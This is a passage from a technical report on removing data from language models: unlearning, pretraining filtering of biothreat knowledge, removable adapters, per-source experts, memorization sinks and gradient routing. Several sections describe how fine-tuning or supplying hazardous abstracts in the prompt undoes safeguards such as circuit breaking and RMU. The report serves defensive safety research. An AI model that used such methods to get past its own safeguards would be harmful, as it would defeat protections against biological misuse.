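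In these tests, the data to remove came at the very end of training. Rezaei and colleagues also tested a model with 1 billion weights that trained on about 20 million tokens of web text after TOFU. MSA still came close to the retrained model on most measures when the checkpoint was from before TOFU, but did worse when it was from after. Because trillions of tokens might follow the woman's posts in pretraining, the evidence that MSA works is stronger for recently added data than for data from early pretraining.

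## Training a filtered base and adding removable data in adapters

Replay takes almost as much compute as full retraining when the forget set is scattered through pretraining. A developer can avoid this by excluding from pretraining any data that someone may later ask to remove. The developer trains the base model on everything else, freezes its weights, and then adds the removable data by training a small component, such as an adapter. A removal request then affects only that component. The removal is exact if the base never trained on the data, so the design depends on how well the developer filters.

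### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining

O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning about biological threats. They used WMDP's biology questions, which cover fairly harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for about 6,000 terms that are typical of biothreat papers. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
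2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as hazardous.

The filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, which would cost about $5,800 at the rental price used above for Olmo 3. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model did.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two blocked terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Another version used the classifier only in the last 50 billion tokens, a phase with more high-quality text. Filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing on WMDP questions asked without the four options. The filtered models showed no clear loss of ability outside biology. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI,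 the non-profit that led the work, concludes from this that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

Filtering also held up better than safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when a forbidden topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model.

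EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness because it expects that an attacker with enough good data could defeat the filter. An attacker who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run ten thousand, so the main obstacle is likely to be finding the data. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biothreat papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

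The approach seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues cite models trained on data with toxic text filtered out, which sometimes resisted attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to help with a pathogen, but can be rude without such specific knowledge. Their own experiments covered one model size, one topic and multiple-choice questions.

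### Filtering words instead of documents

When a long, otherwise harmless thesis contains one dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the paragraph or discard the entire thesis. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In one variant, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces the medical tokens, so the model never reads them.

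The researchers measured the effect of filtering as a compute ratio, the share of the baseline's training compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. On medical text, the largest model trained with blanks did only as well as an unfiltered model given about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the ratio was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, but did not affect more distant subjects.

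Rathi and Radford also used the same models to compare how well filtering and RMU resist tampering. RMU is an approximate unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of a topic towards random values. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical text each 1.8-billion-weight model needed to match the unfiltered one. The model trained with blanks needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, but the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Larger models also recovered with less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining. So the large advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering may not hold for every topic, model and safeguard.

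### Anthropic's experiment and what developers disclose

For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic built six classifiers to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, did best on synthetic test documents but was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model instead.

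Chen and colleagues also tried combining the small model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a two-step filter. It did not help, and the model trained on its output scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real training data. A developer choosing a filter should therefore both measure how well the classifier labels test documents and train small models on the filtered data.

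With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and no other ability dropped significantly. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of what the model had scored above chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} \approx 0.33$$

The unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than the 6.9-billion-weight models provide. Chen and colleagues did not test fine-tuning attacks. They described an experiment, not how Anthropic trains its products.

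Developers disclose much less about those. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* reports that the training data for the company's open-weight models was filtered for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The remaining data may still have included biology that could be misused. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

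The documents for newer models are no more specific about hazards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists safety filtering, removal of duplicates and steps to reduce personal information. It also describes respecting websites' opt-out signals. The newspaper publisher could use these to keep its own pages out of future models, but not necessarily copies on other sites. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes excluding sites that mainly collect personal data, which might or might not include a patients' forum. Anthropic mentions data cleaning and filtering for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in similarly general terms.

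Anthropic has met a need much like the safety team's without removing anything from the weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5, a model for general release, and Mythos 5, a model for vetted partners. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A company can use such safeguards when it runs the model on its own servers, but they offer no protection once someone else has the weights.

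### Adding data in layers that can be switched off

After training the filtered base, the developer needs a way to add removable data. The method by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, called S3T, keeps the slices used in SISA but trains LoRA adapters on them. With five slices, it works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the base and trains an adapter on its final layer, using slice 1.
2. The developer freezes that adapter and trains one on the layer below, using slices 1 and 2.
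3. This continues downwards until the fifth adapter has trained on all five slices.

Real models have many more than five layers, so each slice can have a group of layers.

Suppose a removal request covers data in slice 3. The developer switches off the third, fourth and fifth adapters, which all trained on that slice, and leaves the first two on. This restores the model as it was after the second step, before any training on slice 3, so the removal is exact. SISA would need a separate checkpoint for each step, but here one saved model contains them all.

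Switching off the adapters takes almost no computation, but the model also loses everything else in slice 3, and all of slices 4 and 5. To limit the loss, the developer trains several sets of adapters in advance, each with the slices in a different order. Rotating the order is the simplest choice.

| Training order | Usable after a request hits slice 3 | Usable after another hits slice 1 |
|---|---|---|
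| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | None |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 1, 2 | 5 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 1, 2 | 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | None | None |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 2 | 2 |

After the first request, the developer switches to the set trained in the order 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 and keeps four of the five slices. After the second, the developer keeps only slices 4 and 5 from that set. Slice 2 contains no data that has to be removed, but its adapter in that set was also trained on slice 1.

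Rotation also delays the point at which nothing usable is left. If each request is equally likely to hit any of $L$ slices, a single order fails as soon as one hits its first slice, which takes $L$ requests on average. With $L$ rotated orders, every slice comes first in one of them, so some adapter remains usable until requests have hit all the slices. That takes on average

$$L\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{L}\right)$$

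requests, or 11.4 instead of 5 when there are five slices. Training more than $L$ orders cannot delay the failure any further, though it can leave a better model in the meantime. In a test with five shards of 32 slices each, eight orders let S3T handle 1.6 times as many requests as SISA.

This requires the developer to train five sets of adapters instead of one before any request arrives. If some data is more likely to need removal, the developer can choose training orders that place it late. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of data from younger users, who may ask for deletion more often.

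Training slice by slice with S3T did little harm to Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights, which were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. The 13-billion-weight model averaged 61.4 on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning before fine-tuning, 63.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.5 with S3T. However, fine-tuning added only two points, so these tests mostly measured what the base model had already learned and provide little evidence that the adapters can hold a large body of new facts. The removal experiments used image models, not Llama.

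### Prompts, examples, merged models and datastores

Removable data can also go into tuned prompts instead of adapters. Tuned prompts are small sets of numbers that training adjusts and the model receives along with each input. *LMEraser* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an image model pretrained on public pictures, groups the private pictures by similarity, and trains one prompt and one small classifier for each group. The prompt is a frame of altered pixels around the picture. A new picture gets the prompt of the group it most resembles.

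To remove a picture, the developer retrains its group's prompt and classifier. This took an average of 12 seconds to four minutes, depending on the dataset, compared with about half an hour or more when a single prompt served all the private data. The groups are based on a random sample of the pictures, so removing a sampled picture also requires regrouping the pictures. Xu and colleagues tested only image classification.

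A language model can also learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any training. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability in a removal method called ERASE. The method sorts the available examples into groups by meaning and puts the most central one from each group in the prompt. Removing an example could shift the groups and change which of the remaining examples belong in the prompt. ERASE therefore rounds each group's centre to a coarse grid, so that removing one example rarely moves it.

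Removal then costs practically nothing, but the longer prompt makes every query more expensive. Muresanu and colleagues calculated how many queries a developer can serve per removal request before fine-tuning becomes cheaper. If $U$ is the computation for one removal and $I$ the computation for one query, the break-even point on a task about sports, with two examples in the prompt, is

$$\frac{U_{\text{fine-tuning}}-U_{\text{ERASE}}}{I_{\text{ERASE}}-I_{\text{fine-tuning}}} = \frac{71\times10^{12}-0}{(20.7-7.0)\times10^{9}} \approx 5{,}200$$

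With four examples, the break-even point falls to about 2,600. A popular chatbot would pass either number quickly. But the fine-tuning in this comparison was very small, and fine-tuning that took more compute would raise the break-even point. Handling requests in batches would lower it. ERASE was also clearly less accurate than fine-tuning on some of the 15 tasks.

SIFT-Masks, the masked merging method by Kuo and colleagues, removes a source by fine-tuning on it again. This is a drawback for privacy requests, because the source's data must still exist when the request arrives. The method can retain what a model learns from real text, though. In a test that merged 100 copies of a model, each fine-tuned on a different medical paper, the merged model scored 80.7 with masks and 37.4 without.

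A searchable datastore keeps the documents outside the model. For each question, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. To remove a document, the developer deletes it along with its index entries and any cached copies, without changing the model's weights. Filtered models can still use hazardous abstracts in the prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but useful here. EleutherAI suggests that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. The safety team could then serve the biosecurity laboratory with the same filtered model it releases to the public. In the experiment, however, each question came with the right abstract, which a real search would sometimes fail to find.

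| Method | Where the added data goes | How to remove an item | Main continuing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3T | LoRA layers | Switch off the affected layers | Several sets of adapters to store |
| LMEraser | One prompt and classifier per group | Retrain the group's prompt and classifier | Matching each input to a group |
| ERASE | Examples in the prompt | Choose the examples again | Longer prompts |
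| SIFT-Masks | Merged weights and masks | Repeat one fine-tuning and subtract it | One mask per source, 1/32 the size of the model |
| Datastore | Documents outside the model | Delete the document and its index entries | Search and longer prompts |

A datastore looks like the best choice for the publisher's archive if users mainly want facts from particular articles. It is less suitable if the developer wants the model to learn something from the archive as a whole, such as how reporting on a subject changed over forty years, because a prompt can hold only a few articles.

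### How much an adapter can hold

The laboratory needs more than a few looked-up facts, so the safety team might prefer to train a virology adapter. But *Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence against relying on one. After fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat papers, the filtered models still had less knowledge of the subject than the model pretrained on such material. Some of those runs used LoRA and others changed all the weights. The filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning is a good defence against an attacker, but it also makes it hard for the laboratory to add the knowledge back.

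The developer can do better than an attacker because it can train the adapter on everything the filter removed. With the strictest filter, that would be about 42 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, if the removed documents were of average length. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned filtered models until their loss on medical text matched that of unfiltered models. But training on 42 billion tokens is closer to a second stage of pretraining than to ordinary fine-tuning, and a small adapter may not have the capacity to learn it all. The adapter in the earlier LoRA example was only 0.4% of the size of the matrix beside it. This is one reason to train removable modules during pretraining instead.

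### What the base may already contain

The exact guarantees here cover only data that the developer added after freezing the base. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, assume that no request concerns pretraining data. If the woman's forum posts were in the pretraining data, switching off an adapter does not remove their influence. A developer who builds on another company's open-weight model often cannot check whether they were, because few such companies publish their training data.

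Even a careful filter misses some of what it should remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from short phrases in otherwise English documents. They found that a poor classifier can still work well if the developer sets its threshold low enough to catch more, though this also discards more harmless text. That may be enough for the virology request, where the safety team can measure the base's knowledge of the subject. But in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models, and he expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

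A single missed copy breaks the guarantee to the publisher. If the filter let the German translation of an article into pretraining, the developer can delete the original from the datastore or drop the adapter that learned it, but would have to replay or retrain the base model to remove the translation exactly.

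## Giving each data source its own parameters

A small adapter may not have room for everything a model can learn from a large archive. A developer can instead give each source a full-sized module, or assign it a fixed set of neurons inside one shared model. Both designs suit requests that name a source, such as the newspaper publisher's, but differ in how many sources they can handle and how strongly they guarantee that the data is removed.

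### How FlexOlmo adds an expert for each owner

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network comes after attention and processes every token separately. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are alternative versions of this network. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, used this structure to let several data owners contribute to one model without showing each other their data:

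1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public data and gives each owner a copy.
2. Each owner builds a mixture of two experts, both of which start as copies of the public feed-forward network. The owner freezes one of them, along with the attention weights and everything else in the model, and trains the other on its own data.
3. The owner also trains a router row, a list of numbers that sets how strongly the router favours the new expert for a given token.
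4. The developer puts all the experts into one model and stacks their rows to form its router.

If $x$ is the vector that represents a token and $r_i$ is the row for expert $M_i$, the expert's score is $r_i \cdot x$. The layer runs the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} \text{softmax}(r \cdot x)_i \, M_i(x)$$

During training, each owner's expert competes only with the public one, but in the merged model it also competes with the experts of all the other owners. To prepare for this, Shi and colleagues add a negative number $b_i$ to its score, so that it beats the public expert only when

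$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

The expert then specialises in tokens that clearly resemble its owner's data. Training it beside the frozen public expert matters even more, and raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7 in a test with four experts.

When an owner opts out, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router row. The model needs no further training.

The public model had 7 billion weights and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Seven more datasets stood in for restricted data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The merged model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token, because the router picks four of the eight experts.

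Both the full paper and the shorter conference version, *FlexOLMo*, report an average gain of 41% over the public model, but the full paper's table of results shows a gain of 24%, from 42.4 to 52.4 averaged over all the tests. Mathematics and code account for about half of that rise. In the four-expert test, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data apart, scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice the computation and 46.3 with equal computation.

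Shi and colleagues tested an opt-out by removing the news expert. The model became worse at writing news, and its other abilities hardly changed. But in the news test, another language model rates how well an article is continued, so the result can't show whether the model has lost any particular fact. The public model, which has no news expert, scored 76.0 on that test, compared with 80.7 for the full model, so the score had little room to fall. The argument that opting out removes the data therefore depends on how the model was built.

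### When dropping an expert is exact removal

As with an adapter on a filtered base, deleting an expert and its row removes the owner's data exactly if no other part of the model has ever trained on it. That depends on two conditions, and the published experiments don't fully meet either.

The guarantee holds only if the restricted data is absent from the public data and from every other owner's data. A single syndicated copy of an article in the public data would break it. Shi and colleagues designed their sets not to overlap, but they used a classifier that sorts documents by type to separate the news and creative writing from the same web crawl that supplied the public data. An article that the classifier mistook for another type of document would have stayed in the public set, as would a blog post that quoted an article at length.

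Sorting data by type also puts many publishers' articles into one expert. If one publisher opts out, the developer has to drop the news expert or retrain it without that publisher's articles, which takes another 50 billion tokens.

The other condition is that nobody trains the merged model. Shi and colleagues describe an optional step that violates this condition. For each owner, they train a classifier on 250,000 restricted documents and 250,000 public ones, and use it to pick the public documents that most resemble the restricted ones. They then tune all the router rows together on these proxy documents and other public data, 5 billion tokens in total. Deleting an owner's expert later does not undo the effects on everyone's rows of using the restricted data to choose documents and of having the expert in the model during tuning.

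This is more a flaw in the proof than a practical leak, because the router has only about a million weights (32 layers × eight experts × 4,096 numbers per row), far too few to store a newspaper's archive. Developers can easily avoid the flaw by skipping the tuning, which lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, or by repeating it without the departing owner's proxies, which takes 0.5% as many tokens as training the public model did.

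Fine-tuning the merged model to work as a chatbot would be a bigger problem, because it usually changes far more weights. To keep removal exact, the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning after every opt-out.

Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, replace router training with a direct calculation. They run text from every source through the model and, for each layer, add up

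$$A = \sum x x^{\top}, \qquad b = \sum x y^{\top}$$

where $x$ is a token's vector and $y$ marks which source it came from. The router's weights are then $(A + \lambda I)^{-1} b$, with a constant $\lambda$ that keeps the calculation stable, before a final rescaling. To remove a source, the developer subtracts its share of both sums and calculates the router again.

Fanì and Ersoy describe this as exact, but that seems true only if the developer also recomputes the remaining sources' sums. Their method averages the attention weights of the owners' models, and every source's sums depend on that average, which changes after a removal. FlexOlmo would not have this problem because its attention weights are frozen and shared. Calculating FlexOlmo's router this way looks like a good alternative to joint tuning, although Fanì and Ersoy's experiments did not combine the two.

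Other work gives up separation to get better scores. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) chooses more varied proxy documents, mixes them into each expert's training, and then trains all the experts together on everyone's proxies. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, this scored 81.6% on three tests of common sense, compared with 77.5% for FlexOlmo's method. But after this joint training, each expert's weights depend partly on the others, so deleting one no longer removes its owner's influence exactly.

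Jiang and colleagues also point out that a FlexOlmo router row starts as the average embedding of the owner's documents, which reveals a summary of private data. Training then changes the row, though, so the published version is no longer the plain average. The expert can reveal more. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, gave models the first 32 tokens of each and let them try ten times to continue it. A model trained on the set produced near-copies of 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert 0.7%, and the public model 0.1%. The public model had not trained on the set, so its matches probably occurred because some texts are easy to predict. Anyone who downloaded an expert before its owner opted out still has whatever the expert memorised.

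### Smaller experts, and experts without labels

A full expert has 4.33 billion weights, which is a lot for one data owner. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) shrank the six publicly available FlexOlmo experts. They subtracted the public expert's weights from each owner's expert and approximated the differences with pairs of thin matrices, as in a LoRA adapter. The width of these matrices, called the rank, sets the expert's size. At rank 64, an expert has 92.9 million weights.

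The resulting model had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion and a higher average score, 47.18 compared with 45.46. The comparison slightly favors the smaller model, because Pirchert and colleagues chose each expert's rank by its score on one of the six groups of tests that make up the average. The mathematics expert did slightly worse at every size they considered worthwhile.

The news expert was compressed to rank 1, the smallest possible. None of the six groups tests knowledge of the news, so the compression may have discarded most of what the news data contributed without lowering the score. A developer who compresses the publisher's expert should test it on questions about the publisher's articles. Compression doesn't weaken the guarantee, since it uses only the owner's expert and the public one. But when the owner opts out, the developer has to delete the full-sized original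 as well as the compressed version.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets groups of experts form without source labels. The model has 14 billion weights and 128 experts, including one that processes every token. For each training document, the router picks a pool of experts to suit the whole document, and every token has to use experts from that pool. Pools came to specialise in subjects such as health, politics and news reporting, whereas experts in an ordinary mixture specialised in things like prepositions and proper names. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered scores on it by about 1 percentage point, compared with more than 10 for an ordinary mixture.

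Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off a subject in this way, but they did not test it. They showed that a few experts are enough to handle a subject. Removing the subject would require the remaining experts to hold little information about it. EMO gives the publisher no guarantee of removal, because every document trains the attention weights and the always-active expert, and rival newspapers would share a pool of experts.

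### Why source-specific facts settle in sinks

Separate experts also can't learn from each other's sources, and there are too many to manage if every forum user or article counts as a source. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to keep one shared model while collecting memorised text in known parts of it.

The researchers first tried masking the gradients so that repeated texts could change only certain neurons in the feed-forward networks, and all other text could change only the rest. (Neurons are the intermediate values these networks compute for each token.) The model learned less from the repeated texts. Deleting the neurons reserved for those texts also made the model worse on ordinary text, because the remaining neurons had adapted to the presence of the deleted ones.

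The memorization sinks method divides a model's neurons into two groups. Backbone neurons are active for every text and learn from all of them. The rest are sinks, and each text activates its own fixed selection of them. Training tends to put memorised details in the sinks, although nothing forces them there.

To see why, suppose in a toy example that only one source contains a certain fact, and the model predicts that fact correctly when a backbone weight and a sink weight add up to 1. Every pass over the source raises each weight by a quarter of the gap between their sum and 1. Between passes, training on other sources halves the backbone weight but doesn't change the sink weight. The table gives the weights just before the next pass.

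| Passes so far | Backbone weight | Sink weight | Backbone weight in a model without sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The sink keeps what it learns, so each pass leaves less to learn and the backbone learns less. Training on other sources then erodes the little the backbone has learned. A fact found in many sources ends up in the backbone instead, because all of those sources raise the backbone weight, while only a source's own text raises the weights of its sinks.

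In the toy example, the backbone weight is twice as high right after a pass as before the next one. A source that the model trains on in its last few steps may therefore leave more in the backbone than one it trained on earlier. This is consistent with what Ghosal and colleagues observed in a small model, whose backbone seemed to memorise repeated stories at first and lose them later in training.

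The first tests removed only part of the memorised text. When researchers repeated 100 children's stories 128 times each, an ordinary model's loss on them fell almost to zero. With the sinks switched off, the loss was about two-thirds of that of a model that had not memorised them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The method tolerated wrong identifiers on up to about 10% of the repetitions but worked much less well at 50%, so most copies of a text need the same identifier. These tests switched off the whole pool at once, which cannot remove one source and keep the rest.

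### Six million Wikipedia articles

In June 2026, Ghosal and colleagues published NULLs, a design that links the sinks to sources. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, making seven passes over the data, and treated every article as a source. Each feed-forward network had 500 backbone neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks. Each article's title seeded a pseudo-random number generator, which always picked the same 100 sinks for that article. This selection is the article's mask.

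To test the model's recall of facts from the articles, the researchers turned sentences from them into fill-in-the-blank questions. They divided the probability the model gave the right answer by the average probability it gave plausible wrong ones, and counted a ratio above 1 as recall. They tested the model with the article's own mask, then with the mask of the most similar other article.

They also trained models without the target articles and used the results to sort the facts into three groups. Unique facts are those that a retrained model got wrong. Inferred facts appear in only one article, but a retrained model could still predict them. Shared facts appear in several articles. With the article's mask withheld, the ratio for unique facts fell sharply, while inferred and shared facts were retained, much as they were after retraining. The retrained model scored low on unique facts by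 definition, but NULLs also failed on them, which is the useful result.

Two approximate unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, did much worse. Both train a finished model to make the unwanted text less likely, and both damaged the model's recall of facts from similar articles about as fast as they removed facts from the target article.

NULLs seem to lose little general ability, though the evidence is weak. They averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. But on one of those tests, the two models scored only 53% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%.

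A second experiment removed a larger source. Ghosal and colleagues trained another model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, gave each cluster a mask, and gave the books a mask of their own. For comparison, they trained a model on the web text alone.

With the books' mask withheld, NULLs matched the comparison model on four tests:

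- It found the text of the books about equally surprising.
- It did about equally well on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions.
- Prompts optimised to extract passages worked about equally badly.
- When researchers fine-tuned both models on part of the books, their loss on the rest fell at about the same rate. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within ten steps.

Given the first sentence of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with the mask on, and about a city council meeting with the mask withheld. The fine-tuning result is the most impressive, because a model that had merely learned to avoid the subject would have relearned it faster. But all the experiments used 1-billion-weight models and stopped after pretraining, so nobody knows whether the separation survives fine-tuning into a chatbot.

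### Withholding a mask or erasing the neurons

In these experiments, Ghosal and colleagues removed a source by ceasing to use its mask. The weights did not change, so they still contain the source's information. Like the safeguards on Fable 5, this offers no protection once someone else has the weights, because anyone who also has the code can regenerate an article's mask from its title. The fine-tuning test also assumes that the attacker leaves the mask off. Withholding the mask would probably not satisfy a ban like the Munich court's on holding songs in a model.

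The developer can instead set the weights of the source's sinks to zero permanently. But sources share sinks. With 6 million articles and 100 sinks each, every one of the 8,000 neurons belongs to about 75,000 articles. Two articles share an average of

$$\frac{100 \times 100}{8{,}000} = 1.25$$

sinks in each layer, so erasing one article disables 1.25% of another's. That does little harm once, but the damage accumulates. After the developer erases $m$ sources, the expected share of another source's sinks that no longer work is

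$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{8{,}000}\right)^{m}$$

| Sources erased | Share of every other source's sinks disabled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 55 | 50% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 366 | 99% |

Erasing 55 articles out of 6 million disables about half of each remaining article's sinks, and erasing 366 leaves almost none. This could severely reduce what the model knows. When Ghosal and colleagues varied the number of sinks in a smaller experiment, the average ratio for facts from single articles was about 5.8 with 250 sinks per article, but with 50 it fell to about 1, the borderline for knowing a fact. Losing sinks after training might be worse than never having them, since the remaining sinks were trained to work with the disabled ones.

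How soon this matters depends on the number of requests. At one request per million items, the rate Bourtoule and colleagues considered realistic, six requests would arrive here, disabling about 7% of each remaining source's sinks. A larger pool would also help, but keeping the loss below 10% after 1,000 erasures with 100 sinks per source would require about 950,000 neurons in each layer, nearly 120 times as many as in the experiment. It might be more practical to withhold masks as requests arrive and leave those sources out of the next model, if the requesters accept the delay.

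### Choosing a mask for a query

Unlike a training document, a user's question has no source identifier, so the system has to infer which mask to apply. NULLs stores an embedding for each source, which is the average of the source's token vectors. It computes an embedding for the user's text in the same way and applies the mask of the source whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

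This works best when a question concerns a single source. If a user asks how two newspapers reported the same strike, the system applies only one mask, so the model can use what is specific to one newspaper but not the other. Ghosal and colleagues leave such questions to future work. They also supplied the correct mask themselves when they tested what the model knew about an article, so the results don't show how often the system would find the right one among 6 million.

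After a removal, the system has to skip the withheld source and use the next most similar one. For the publisher's article, that could easily be a syndicated copy on another newspaper's site, which is one more reason to give all the copies the same mask. The developer should also delete the source's stored embedding, because it was calculated from the removed text.

FlexOlmo's router selects experts separately for each token and layer and can combine several, so it handles mixed questions better. Deleting an expert also ensures that the router can't select it by mistake.

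### A few large sources or millions of small ones

The choice between the two designs depends largely on the number of sources. The table shows the size of one FlexOlmo or FlexMoRE expert multiplied by the number of sources.

| Sources | Full experts | Rank 64 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 billion weights | 0.65 billion | 0.16 billion |
| 1,000 | 4.3 trillion | 93 billion | 23 billion |
| 6 million | 26,000 trillion | 557 trillion | 140 trillion |

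A thousand compressed experts are feasible, especially as the model runs only a few of them at a time, but six million are not. Besides storage, each expert needs enough text to learn from. An archive of 100,000 articles with 1,000 tokens each contains 0.1 billion tokens, about 1% of FlexOlmo's smallest set. Each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 50 billion tokens, which would mean 500 passes over such an archive and would probably produce an expert that reproduces the articles word for word. A small adapter, or one expert for a group of publishers whose licences end on the same date, would make more sense.

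Separate experts are the better choice for a few owners with large collections that appear nowhere else in the training data. The developer can prove the removal using the record of what each part trained on, and nothing of the source remains in the model file. Sinks can handle millions of sources, but their guarantee is weaker because the backbone trains on every source, and developers can only measure by experiment how much of each one it retains. When Ghosal and colleagues made the pool of sink neurons smaller, so that masks overlapped more, slightly more source-specific knowledge leaked into the backbone.

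Sinks suit the woman's request because eight forum posts are too few to train an expert on, but the developer must have given all eight posts the same mask before training. The developer could then either tell her only that the model no longer uses what it learned from her posts, or erase the sinks and slightly damage what the model learned from everyone else. The virology request names a topic instead of a source, so it needs a module that collects knowledge from many sources.

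## Confining hazardous knowledge to removable modules during pretraining

To meet the virology request, the safety team needs one version of the model for the public and another for the biosecurity laboratory. A developer can try to produce both versions with a single training run by adding a virology module at the start, steering what the model learns about virology into that module, and deleting it from the public version.

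### Steering updates with gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a general way to control which weights learn from which text. A training program computes gradients by working backwards from the loss, through the network's intermediate values, to the weights. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a chosen number at each connection along the way. If $v$ is an intermediate value and each $u$ is a value that depends directly on it, the rule for document $i$ is

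$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient at that connection, so no update from document $i$ reaches the weights behind it through that connection. The model still uses all its weights to make predictions, because the rule changes only the backward pass.

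Cloud and colleagues used this rule to build a removal method called Expand, Route, Ablate. The developer adds extra neurons to some layers, trains the model from scratch while sending updates from the forget set mainly to those neurons, and then deletes them. A few steps of training on retained data repair some of the damage caused by the deletion.

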